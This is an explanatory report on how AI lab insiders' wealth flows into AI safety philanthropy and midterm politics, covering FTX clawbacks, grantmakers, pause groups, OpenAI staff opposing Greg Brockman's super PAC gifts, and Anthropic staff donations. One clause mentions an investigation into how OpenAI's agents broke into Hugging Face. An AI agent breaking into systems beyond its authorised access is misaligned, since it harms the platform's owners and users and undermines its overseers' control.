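Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, with AI safety among its priorities. By the end of June it had made or committed to 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

On 10 November the fund's staff resigned together and warned that it probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers.

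Groups that were relying on promised FTX grants lost them. FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects the failed company's assets to repay its creditors, could also demand back money that groups had already received. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several effective altruist organisations, agreed to pay the estate $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a technical safety group, said it would return its $1.25 million. The estate also sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million in payments.

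US bankruptcy law lets an estate sue to recover what a company transferred in the two years before it filed, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. The estate can win by showing that the company was insolvent at the time of the transfer and got less than fair value in return. A charity gives its donor nothing that creditors could sell, so almost any gift from an insolvent company is open to such a claim. Neither good faith alone nor having spent the money on salaries is a defence.

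### Why donated shares are safer, and where they aren't

An Anthropic engineer's vested shares belong to her. If she gave some to a research institute and the company later failed, its creditors could pursue the company's assets, but not the donated shares or the money the institute had made by selling them. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, made the same point to Transformer, saying that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned equity even if the whole AI industry collapsed.

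The exceptions mostly concern the donor's own debts. If she had borrowed heavily against her stock and was already insolvent when she gave it away, her creditors could make the same argument as FTX's estate. Issuing new stock does not use up cash that creditors could otherwise have claimed, so the shares that Anthropic adds as a match differ from the FTX case even though they come from the company.

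Lawful donations can also shrink when the donor's shares fall. Moskovitz's fortune shrank in 2022, when shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost almost two-thirds of their value. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, cut its planned support that year for charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $500 million to $350 million. In November it paused most new commitments in its programme on long-term risks, which covered AI. FTX, Open Philanthropy's main new competitor, collapsed the same month.

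Anthropic's donors could produce a similar funding squeeze, since everything they have promised is in one company's stock. Having many of these donors would not protect a safety group much, because their shares would all lose value at the same time. Once the group receives the shares, it can sell them and hold less volatile assets. Until then, it would be wise to plan around a pessimistic price, as Tallinn did.

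### The funders who owned part of a lab

Buterin is the only one of these funders not known to have founded or invested in a major AI lab.

| Funder | Connection to a lab | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Early investor in DeepMind; led Anthropic's $124 million first round in 2021 | Still an Anthropic shareholder |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Invested in the same Anthropic round | Moved the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 |
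| Sam Bankman-Fried | Led Anthropic's $580 million second round in 2022 | FTX's estate sold its shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion |
| Elon Musk | Co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and xAI in 2023 | Left OpenAI's board in 2018 |

Money from people worried about AI was important to Anthropic from the start, judging by the sizes of its funding rounds reported on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. These funders also paid for research into the dangers of advanced AI, which Anthropic and other companies are now building.

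In March 2017, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, more than five times what it had given Berkeley the year before. It said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the extra money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its write-up of the grant that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

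Influence bought this way did not last. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, and Karnofsky had left the board by the end of 2021. Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

Moskovitz then backed Anthropic, where he served as a board observer who could attend meetings but not vote. The day Anthropic listed, he was publicly unhappy with it too. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the newspaper, adding that every frontier lab should slow down. A spokesman said the couple had already transferred their stake, worth billions of dollars at the listing, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it, but he declined to name the nonprofit. Outsiders cannot tell who controls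 those shares or whether any proceeds will go to AI safety.

Giving up the stake removed an obvious reason for Moskovitz to keep quiet, but it may not be why he spoke out. He may already have been losing faith in the company, which would explain both the gift and the criticism.

Tallinn is a harder case because he kept his shares. Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021 while looking for investors, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). The stake is reportedly worth about $18 billion (Faisal, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, 2026). At his 2024 rate of $51 million a year, Tallinn would need about 350 years to give that much away. That comparison is a little unfair, because most of the $18 billion is very recent and he could not easily have sold the shares before the listing.

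Tallinn has said he invests in labs to stay in conversation with the people building AI and to take up investment that would otherwise go to investors who care less about safety.

The argument that Tallinn's investment took up room works only if someone else would have invested anyway. In early 2021 Anthropic was a new company with no product, and few investors were looking for one like it. If Amodei would have struggled to fill the round without Tallinn, then Tallinn helped create another competitor in the race he now wants to stop. If other investors were waiting, his money had little effect on the pace of that race and gave him some access to the company. There is no way to know which is true, and Tallinn's case for access would be stronger if he could point to something Anthropic did differently because he was there.

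Tallinn has been tough on Anthropic. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people lose control of AI, and he called for a halt to training new models (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He also took the rare step for a shareholder of praising the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of the company's most advanced models.

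Tallinn's 2025 grant round recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, whose president, Soares, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It also recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which grades the labs on their safety practices, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which helps lab employees who want to raise concerns. Another $548,000 was recommended for METR, an independent evaluator that has criticised Anthropic's risk reporting. Recommenders had a large say in these amounts, but Tallinn could have cut any of them.

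Investors value Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars largely because they expect better models and much higher sales, so a long pause would probably cost Tallinn billions. Tallinn said that people could go on using current models during a moratorium. A cynic could therefore argue that a pause might suit an Anthropic shareholder, because the company would keep its customers while its rivals lost the chance to overtake it. The BBC noted that some critics see industry calls for regulation as similarly self-interested.

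### An employee has a boss

These cases show that a person can own a large stake in a lab, fund its critics and criticise it by name. Tallinn's example counts against the view that shares or donations simply buy silence, but an investor risks much less by speaking out than an employee does.

Tallinn and Moskovitz were rich before Anthropic existed, and the company can't fire them. Tallinn loses money from his BBC interview only if it helps to bring about a moratorium or otherwise lowers the share price, and one interview is unlikely to do either. An engineer who said the same thing could lose her job even if her words had no effect on policy. If she had $3 million in unvested shares, she would forfeit them the week her employer dismissed her. She would also lose her salary and daily contact with her colleagues, and other labs might be wary of hiring her.

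Employees also have more to disclose than investors do. Any well-read member of the public could make Moskovitz's complaint that AI is moving too fast. But an engineer may know that her team skipped a particular test before a release, and she has probably signed an agreement not to discuss it. So even if giving doesn't affect how freely wealthy investors express general worries, it might still affect whether employees disclose specific facts.

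Lab employees could adopt parts of Tallinn's grantmaking process. An engineer who is uncomfortable choosing which of her employer's critics to fund could leave the choice to a panel, as he does, and truthfully tell her manager that she did not select them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its funder's name beside every grant, but a group of employees giving through donor-advised funds could use the same process without publishing their names.

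Tallinn and Moskovitz also can't be assumed to be typical even of investors. They are well known in this debate because they speak publicly. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the investor James McClave also took part in Anthropic's first round, and hundreds of firms and individuals have bought shares since. Some of them may well have given to safety groups without saying so publicly, but no one has counted how many.

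## Which groups does the money reach, and does it displace other donors?

Hardly any of the insiders' charitable money has a publicly known recipient yet. The public doesn't know which charities, if any, have received grants from the shares Dario Amodei put into donor-advised funds, and most employees' shares are still locked up. The big AI safety grants on public record come mostly from an older source, Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

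Forecasts of where the new money will go usually start from effective altruism. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reported that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to the movement, which favours causes such as AI safety and global health. Transformer reported that three of them, Amodei, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, have publicly promised at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February, more than twice as many as from the other big labs combined, but they are a tiny part of a workforce in the thousands. Recent hires who joined for the pay may well prefer to give elsewhere, such as to their old universities.

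Charities outside AI are already preparing for new money. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected much more funding for work like GiveWell's. GiveDirectly has stockpiled the $15 mobile phones that poor households need to receive its cash transfers. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that he had connected with a couple of Anthropic employees and expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. The EA Animal Welfare Fund reports in *The animal welfare movement could scale fast* that new money has already reached the movement, but it does not trace that money to AI companies.

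Funding announcements can make giving look larger or smaller than it is. In September, the OpenAI Foundation committed $60 million over three years to AI forecasting for small farmers. *Live models and dashboards of anticipated AI wealth* notes that such totals can include credits and technical support, and that they don't show how much cash has been paid out.

Donor-advised funds will make the money hard to trace even after the lockup ends. The sponsor of these funds reports all its grants to the IRS in one annual list that doesn't show which account each grant came from. If an engineer moves shares into a fund in May 2027 and has it pay a safety group in June, the filing may not appear until November 2028. It would show that the sponsor supported the group, but not that the money came from someone at Anthropic.

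### The advisers in the middle

A rich engineer with a demanding job has little time to compare charities, and many people want to help her choose. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* describes a WhatsApp group in which someone asked for suggestions to pass on to Anthropic employees. Everyone sent in a favourite project, often one that didn't fit the request. The post advises charities not to send cold emails.

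Coefficient Giving advises people who give at least $250,000 a year to AI safety. It draws up a list of recommended grants for each donor, helps donors assess proposals they have found themselves, and can direct them to a pooled fund, which combines several donors' money and chooses the recipients. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) said the organization was advising more than 20 individual donors in the field.

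Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, does similar work and also runs its own funds. It sends reports on its private funds to the donors but does not publish them, adding another layer between an insider and the group she supports.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the EA Forum, estimates how much each of the main funders gives to AI safety. Many of its figures are best guesses, and it may count some money twice because funders also give to one another.

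| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

The total, including the smaller funders, is about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. Longview's increase suggests that it has found new donors, some of whom could work at AI labs, but the bulletin got its 2026 figure by doubling half a year's growth and doesn't identify the donors.

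On these estimates, Coefficient Giving's share of the money falls from about 72% to 56%. The field seems to be getting the wider range of funders that Coefficient Giving has asked for. But if the new donors mostly follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations, the same few dozen people will still choose the grants, and a group they don't like will have no better chance of funding.

### Will lab employees fund the labs' critics?

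Some people in the field expect insiders to favour groups that AI companies find useful. One EA Forum commenter, quoted by Transformer, predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer expected the money to go to alignment research, practical policy proposals and the kind of outside testing that Anthropic's safety policy calls for. It expected little to go to PauseAI and MIRI, which want to stop the development of more powerful AI. It also expected little to go to groups that want less regulation, even though less regulation could be good for AI companies' business.

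Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who used to run Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has given critics some reason to expect this. He argued on the forum LessWrong for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". He also noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company.

The known budgets fit the prediction, though none of the money in the table below is known to come from lab employees.

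| Group | What it does | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Alignment research | $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research | Research on controlling AI systems | More than $70 million over two years, recommended by Coefficient Giving staff |
| Epoch AI | Tracks AI progress | $68 million over three years, recommended by Coefficient Giving staff |
| MIRI | Argues for an international halt | Set out to raise $6 million at the end of 2025 |
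| PauseAI US | Campaigns for a pause | $440,000 budget for 2026 |
| PauseAI (international) | Campaigns for a pause | Less than $600,000 in total since 2023 |

The three largest amounts come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Redwood's money works out at about $35 million a year, or 80 times the budget of PauseAI US. Some of that gap exists because Redwood has to pay for computing time and compete with AI companies for researchers, while PauseAI US has three staff and relies heavily on volunteers. A group can receive a large grant and still scrutinize the labs, as when Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

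Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, alleges corruption at Open Philanthropy. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising appeal, Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy refused in 2023 to look into a pause because its staff "serve Anthropic's interests", and that the reasons it gave were "nonsensical".

The connections behind this accusation are real. Moskovitz and Tuna owned a stake in Anthropic in 2023, which they have since given up, and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. But these connections show only that Open Philanthropy had a possible motive. A funder with no stake in any lab could also have turned down a new protest group because it doubted that protests would work.

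In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, a member of Coefficient Giving's AI team gave general reasons why promising groups go without money, though not in answer to Elmore. The staff member said that a group might do some good with extra money but less than other groups could, or might be waiting for someone to assess it. These reasons are plausible, but a funder that was protecting Anthropic could give the same ones.

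People who replied to Elmore's appeal gave a more ordinary explanation, that reasonable people disagree about how much a pause movement can achieve and how much safety work can happen inside labs. Others blame Elmore's manner. In 2026 the international PauseAI group publicly broke with the leadership of PauseAI US and said it rejected attacks on people's character. In the discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, some commenters thought Elmore's reputation could deter donors, while others defended the harsh approach as a way to change what people feel able to say. The split can't explain a refusal in 2023, but it might make new donors warier.

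One commenter there also said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, had blocked grants to PauseAI because the fund had stopped funding all advocacy. The fund has not confirmed this, and Elmore has named it as a backer of PauseAI US. If the commenter is right, it weakens the idea that funders reject these campaigns to protect the labs, because Tallinn wants a halt to training.

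PauseAI US has other supporters. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000, or 45% of the group's budget for the year. The institute's wealth came mostly from Vitalik Buterin, not from an AI lab.

The prediction about insiders is probably right, but it will be hard to tell why. Someone who thinks building powerful AI is reckless is less likely to take a job at Anthropic. An employee who believes her company makes AI safer would have little reason to fund a campaign to shut it down, even if she owned no shares. A researcher could separate belief from self-interest by checking whether employees who sold their stock but kept the same views became more willing to fund critics, though private donations make that comparison very difficult.

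### Kaufman's case for giving early

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity group SecureBio argued that, given the expected windfall, other donors should give more right away.

He imagined having $200,000 for a charity that would receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. He could give it all now or split it evenly between the two years.

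| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all $200,000 now | $1.2 million | $10 million |
| Gives $100,000 each year | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |

Kaufman normally gives away half his income and was considering drawing on his savings to give more. The second $100,000 increases the charity's budget by 9% if he gives it this year, but only 1% if he waits. If every doubling of the budget does the same amount of good, the money does almost nine times as much good now. Giving now also gives the charity time to hire and train people before the larger sums arrive.

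His argument depends on the money arriving and going to the same charity. He acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, that the listing could take a long time, or that employees might want to fund other things. The listing came sooner than the prediction market he cited had implied, which removes the doubt about timing. What employees will want to fund still matters a great deal for groups like PauseAI US. If insiders are never going to fund it, its donors have no influx of money to get ahead of, and they might do better to spread their gifts over several years.

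Effective altruists have disagreed widely about how much money lab insiders will give. One calculation from early 2025, when Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a $60 billion valuation, was based on the assumptions that founders and employees owned 30% of the company, that half of those shares had been granted and vested, and that 20% of these people would give away 20% of their shares over four years. That comes to 0.6% of the company, or $360 million in total. This is $90 million a year before any match, or $360 million a year with a 3-to-1 match.

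One reader thought the assumption about employees' giving was very optimistic. A separate calculation came to $7.5 billion over 20 years if donors gave away half. A commenter thought half was about ten times too high and guessed a total of $250 million to $1 billion, mostly in the early years.

At the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, the first calculation's assumptions give $9 billion from founders and employees together, or $2.25 billion a year for four years before any match. Those assumptions now look too low, because TechCrunch estimates that employees alone have pledged $23 billion, which doesn't include the founders' 80%. The four-year timetable is more doubtful, since many employees may be too busy to decide quickly.

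### When one gift replaces another

Kaufman advises other donors to give sooner because of Anthropic's money. Economists have more often studied the opposite response, in which people give less because someone else is paying.

Suppose an outside tester needs $4 million, and Coefficient Giving has agreed to cover whatever other donors don't. If an engineer gives $500,000, Coefficient Giving pays $500,000 less, so the tester's budget doesn't change. The engineer has in effect funded whatever Coefficient Giving does with the money it saved. That may be an excellent project, but she didn't choose it and might not approve of it.

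Now suppose the tester refuses to take more than half its money from Coefficient Giving, and other donors have given only $1 million. Coefficient Giving can then give at most $1 million. If the engineer gives $500,000, Coefficient Giving can give another $500,000, and the budget rises from $2 million to $3 million. Coefficient Giving said in 2025 that many of its best grantees did want most of their money to come from elsewhere, so a dollar from another donor could allow about one more dollar from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of its grants.

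Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to fund PauseAI US, so an engineer's gift to the group wouldn't displace any of Coefficient Giving's money. An insider who wants her donation to change what gets done should look for projects and groups that the big funders have turned down. These include some bad projects, as well as the groups most hostile to her employer.

A charity can also cause crowding out by fundraising less after it receives a grant. The economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne examined more than 8,000 US charities in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011) and found that each extra dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents. Most of the drop came from reduced fundraising, and only a little came from donors thinking the charity no longer needed them.

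Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers pooled earlier results in *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (2017). In experiments, people gave 64 cents less on average for each dollar the government added, but outside the laboratory, donations rose slightly. All of this research concerns government money, so a large gift from an engineer might affect other donors differently.

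Andreoni and Payne's result still points to a real danger for safety groups. A director who receives $10 million from a pooled fund has little reason to seek $200 donations. If Anthropic's shares then fall by half and she doesn't get another grant, she'll have few other donors to ask.

Crowding out could also hurt groups that get nothing from insiders. Someone who gives $1,000 a year to PauseAI US might read that AI safety is about to receive billions and decide to support a food bank instead. PauseAI US would lose that $1,000 a year and receive none of the billions.

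So far, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has responded to the expected money by giving more. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The main reasons it gave were that powerful AI may arrive sooner than it had thought and that groups need time to grow before new donors appear. This is Kaufman's argument applied to much larger sums. It isn't clear how much of the increase is additional, because money that Moskovitz and Tuna spend in 2026 won't be available in 2029.

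### How much more can the field use?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving thought AI safety was badly short of money, estimating that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change. It also said it could usually find outside donors grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Coefficient Giving advises donors, so it has an interest in saying this, but its own spending has been consistent with the claim.

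By the following May, Coefficient Giving's staff were saying that very few people could find and check AI safety projects. According to their recruitment post, dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into the field within several years. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

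Scott Alexander, who has helped choose grants for Tallinn's fund, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations, including METR and the research training programme MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He pointed out that Tallinn's fund hires people for a month or two and they manage to give away millions. The Coefficient Giving employee replied that many of the projects the field needed did not exist yet. Someone has to identify the gap, persuade a good founder to fill it and help her get started, which takes far longer than approving an application.

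Both can be right, since existing groups could probably absorb tens of millions of dollars fairly easily, but Anthropic's employees have promised much more. Their pledges and the company's match come to about $76 billion at $95 a share. If they gave it away evenly over ten years and a quarter went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.9 billion a year, slightly more than all the funders in the bulletin expect to give in 2026. Distributing that would take about 63 new grantmakers if each handled $30 million a year. The funders in the bulletin have about 110 staff in total.

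Other causes face similar limits. According to *The $120 Million Question*, the four largest funds in effective animal advocacy could take in about $120 million of new money over the coming year. One percent of the $76 billion would supply that amount every year for more than six years. Global health can expand more easily, because a charity that hands out cash or mosquito nets can often reach more people without designing a new programme.

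Some of the new money will also go to higher pay. *The AI Windfall*, a newsletter by a funder of farm animal welfare, predicts that salaries will rise as charities compete for the same people, and presents this as a good thing. Higher salaries could attract talented staff who would otherwise work elsewhere. But if two safety groups bid against each other for a researcher already in the field, donors pay more for the same work.

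Coefficient Giving has started a programme called Project Tailwind to find founders for new safety organisations. Coefficient Giving thinks that many people working at frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. An engineer who did so would probably be harder for the field to replace than the money from her shares.

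## How have insiders spent their money in politics, and did they also dissent openly?

Political gifts are much easier to trace than charitable ones, because super PACs and candidates must name their donors. Filings for the 2026 midterm elections show that OpenAI researchers gave money to oppose a group their company's president had funded. Some of them also criticised the group publicly. Anthropic's staff gave far more money, but mostly to the side their company already supported.

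### The Brockmans and Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. According to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), it wants light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million.

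Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025. The group said they would give another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, which would bring their total to $50 million. The couple also gave to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. Mission Local reports the same figure, $50 million, but for their gifts to both groups combined.

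Leading the Future denies that it wants to prevent all regulation. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it was looking for members of Congress who would advance "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", as Rozen reported in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (2026). The case for national rules is reasonable, since a company can't easily build a different model for every state. The group points out that a federal law would need 60 votes in the Senate, and it has backed candidates from both parties.

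Its opponents point to the candidates it funds. Two Republicans it supported, Julia Letlow and Amanda McKinney, say on their campaign websites that they oppose "heavy-handed" AI regulation. If Congress overrode the state laws with a weak national one, AI companies would have fewer obligations than they do now.

### OpenAI's staff object

By spring 2026, some OpenAI employees were unhappy about the company's links to the super PAC and about some of OpenAI's own lobbying, including its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which the employees pressed Chris Lehane, head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with the super PAC.

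OpenAI responded on 1 June with a statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said it had given nothing to any super PAC and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also criticised astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one).

Some researchers responded under their own names. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, was happy with the statement but added that "personally I really dislike a lot of things I've heard about LTF". Shantanu Jain said staff could now show congressional aides in writing that no outside group spoke for the company.

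The statement left out that Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC. Nathan Leamer, who runs its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that he had four funders and "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money. FEC filings would show any gift from OpenAI to the super PACs, but Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors. Leamer may have been treating Brockman's money as OpenAI's, which is the confusion the staff were complaining about.

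The argument continued for days on the company's internal Slack, and *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on those messages. About ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

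Brockman never announced this publicly. The New York Times reported it on 30 September, nearly four months later.

### Researchers fund the other side

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with an affiliated nonprofit, launched on 18 June to counter Leading the Future. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, run it with money from tech workers, labour unions and parents. Constantin (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance* that the group started with about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the elections.

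Seven current OpenAI employees gave it more than $215,000, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). Nearly all of that came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing the harm AI might do to society. Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe also gave to several candidates and to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress.

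| Recipient of Cerón Uribe's money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance | $200,000 |
| Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| Scott Wiener's campaign | $14,000 |
| Alex Bores's campaign | $7,000 |
| Manny Rutinel's campaign | $7,000 |
| Total | $428,000 |

The figure for Wiener is twice the usual combined limit for a primary and a general election, so the campaign may have had to refund part of it.

Cerón Uribe publicly explained why he gave money. He told WIRED that his four years of research at OpenAI would go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. He named Brockman as one of the "tech billionaires" who had funded Leading the Future to keep AI unregulated.

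Wolfe criticised Leading the Future in early June, before he donated to Guardrails Alliance. His gift came too late to appear in the super PAC's filing for the period to 30 June, so it can't have prompted the criticism, though the same worry probably motivated both.

Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the gifts could even reflect well on OpenAI, because they suggested that staff felt able to oppose their leaders. OpenAI's June statement said employees were free to donate in a personal capacity. The company wrote it largely to explain Brockman's gift, but it applied equally to Cerón Uribe's.

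Dissent that didn't involve political giving proved riskier. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote to the company's safety bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI said it had fired them for a breach of trust over sensitive information, not for speaking out.

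According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, more than fifty times the number known to have given to Guardrails Alliance by July. Signing is free, so even someone who can't spare $5,000 can do it.

### What made Brockman stop?

According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind, though the group has an obvious interest in saying so.

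The donations to Guardrails Alliance probably had little to do with it. Brockman wrote his Slack message about a week before the group launched, and the press reported the employees' gifts in July. He might have heard privately that colleagues were planning to give, and by then some had also donated to candidates he opposed. But $215,000 is less than 1% of what he and his wife had already given, and it would have posed little threat to Leading the Future.

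The internal argument fits the dates much better, and Brockman mentioned that it was causing a distraction. An unhappy workforce is a serious problem for an AI company because its researchers can easily find work at a rival. OpenAI's staff could create that problem for Brockman without spending any money.

Brockman also seems to have had doubts. He said in a May interview that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions. The second $25 million was due by the end of March, so he was already late when staff confronted Lehane. He may have been hesitating for months, or just slow to pay. Leading the Future didn't need the money urgently. It still had $31 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

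Most likely, Brockman was already wavering and the argument with staff settled the matter. Even then, he said only that he had no plans to give more "at this time", and Leading the Future kept the first $25 million.

Staff may have had some influence on policy too. In the weeks after they objected to the Illinois liability bill, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger one. Build American AI also endorsed the stronger bill, after it had passed. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers, although it had spent millions against Bores, the law's co-author. These changes could also have been tactical, since there is little point in fighting a bill that will pass anyway.

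### Anthropic's staff mostly side with Anthropic

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, an advocacy nonprofit tied to three super PACs: Public First, which is bipartisan; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The Spokesman-Review reported that Anthropic announced the first $20 million in February, saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing its approach.

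Dario Amodei added $1 million of his own money, which went to the Public First super PAC. Transformer, which compiles FEC filings, lists these gifts from Anthropic's staff and executives, including him:

| Recipient | Number of contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 6 | $3.15 million |
| Dream NYC | 6 | $790,000 |
| AnthroPAC | 384 | $360,074 |
| Alex Bores's campaign | 80 | $263,000 |
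| Scott Wiener's campaign | 69 | $202,199 |
| Manny Rutinel's campaign | 68 | $191,863 |
| Defending Our Values | 2 | $105,000 |
| Others | | about $230,000 |
| All recipients | | $5.29 million |

Other published totals are lower. Mission Local counted $2.2 million from employees to Public First, but it left out Amodei's $1 million. Including that brings its total very close to the one in the table. Totals also depend on the date of the count and on how a researcher treats different spellings of an employer's name. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker groups these spellings together and replaces old filings with amended ones.

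A few people gave most of the money. The twelve contributions to Public First and Dream NYC make up about three-quarters of the total. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher, gave all of the $790,000 that went to Dream NYC. If Amodei's $1 million was a single contribution, the other five to Public First averaged $430,000.

The smaller gifts came from a wider group. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that Anthropic's employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March. They gave an average of over $12,500 each, which implies about 70 donors. Candidates control how they spend direct donations, but they don't control super PAC spending.

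AnthroPAC is different because Anthropic set it up. Staff can each give up to $5,000 a year, and the PAC donates to candidates in both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Many large companies have a similar political action committee, usually to support politicians who are good for business.

In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) described Anthropic's workers and executives as "walking in lockstep". The workers' gifts can still be sincere. Many people join Anthropic because they already want stricter AI rules. The RAISE Act applies to the largest developers, so an employee who backed Bores was supporting limits on companies like her own.

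But these gifts reveal little about whether giving affects what donors say publicly. An employee who agrees with her company's policy has no reason to dissent from it, so her silence doesn't suggest she is keeping quiet for money. A gift to a group campaigning to make Anthropic stop training new models would be a better test.

Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, made tiny early political gifts to Democrats, starting with $35 for Bernie Sanders in 2016. In 2022 he also gave $2,900 to Carrick Flynn, a Democrat backed by wealthy effective altruists. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) found that Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, started giving to Republicans in April 2026, and that Brown himself has since donated to Republican causes.

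Anthropic badly needed Republican allies at the time. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Anthropic had sued in March. Brown became its link to the White House, and Shultz regards the donations as a convenient change of image. The couple may also have changed their minds, as many people in technology have. Whatever the motive, donations that help a company's relations with the government shouldn't count as safety funding just because the donor works at a safety-focused lab.

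### The race that Alex Bores lost

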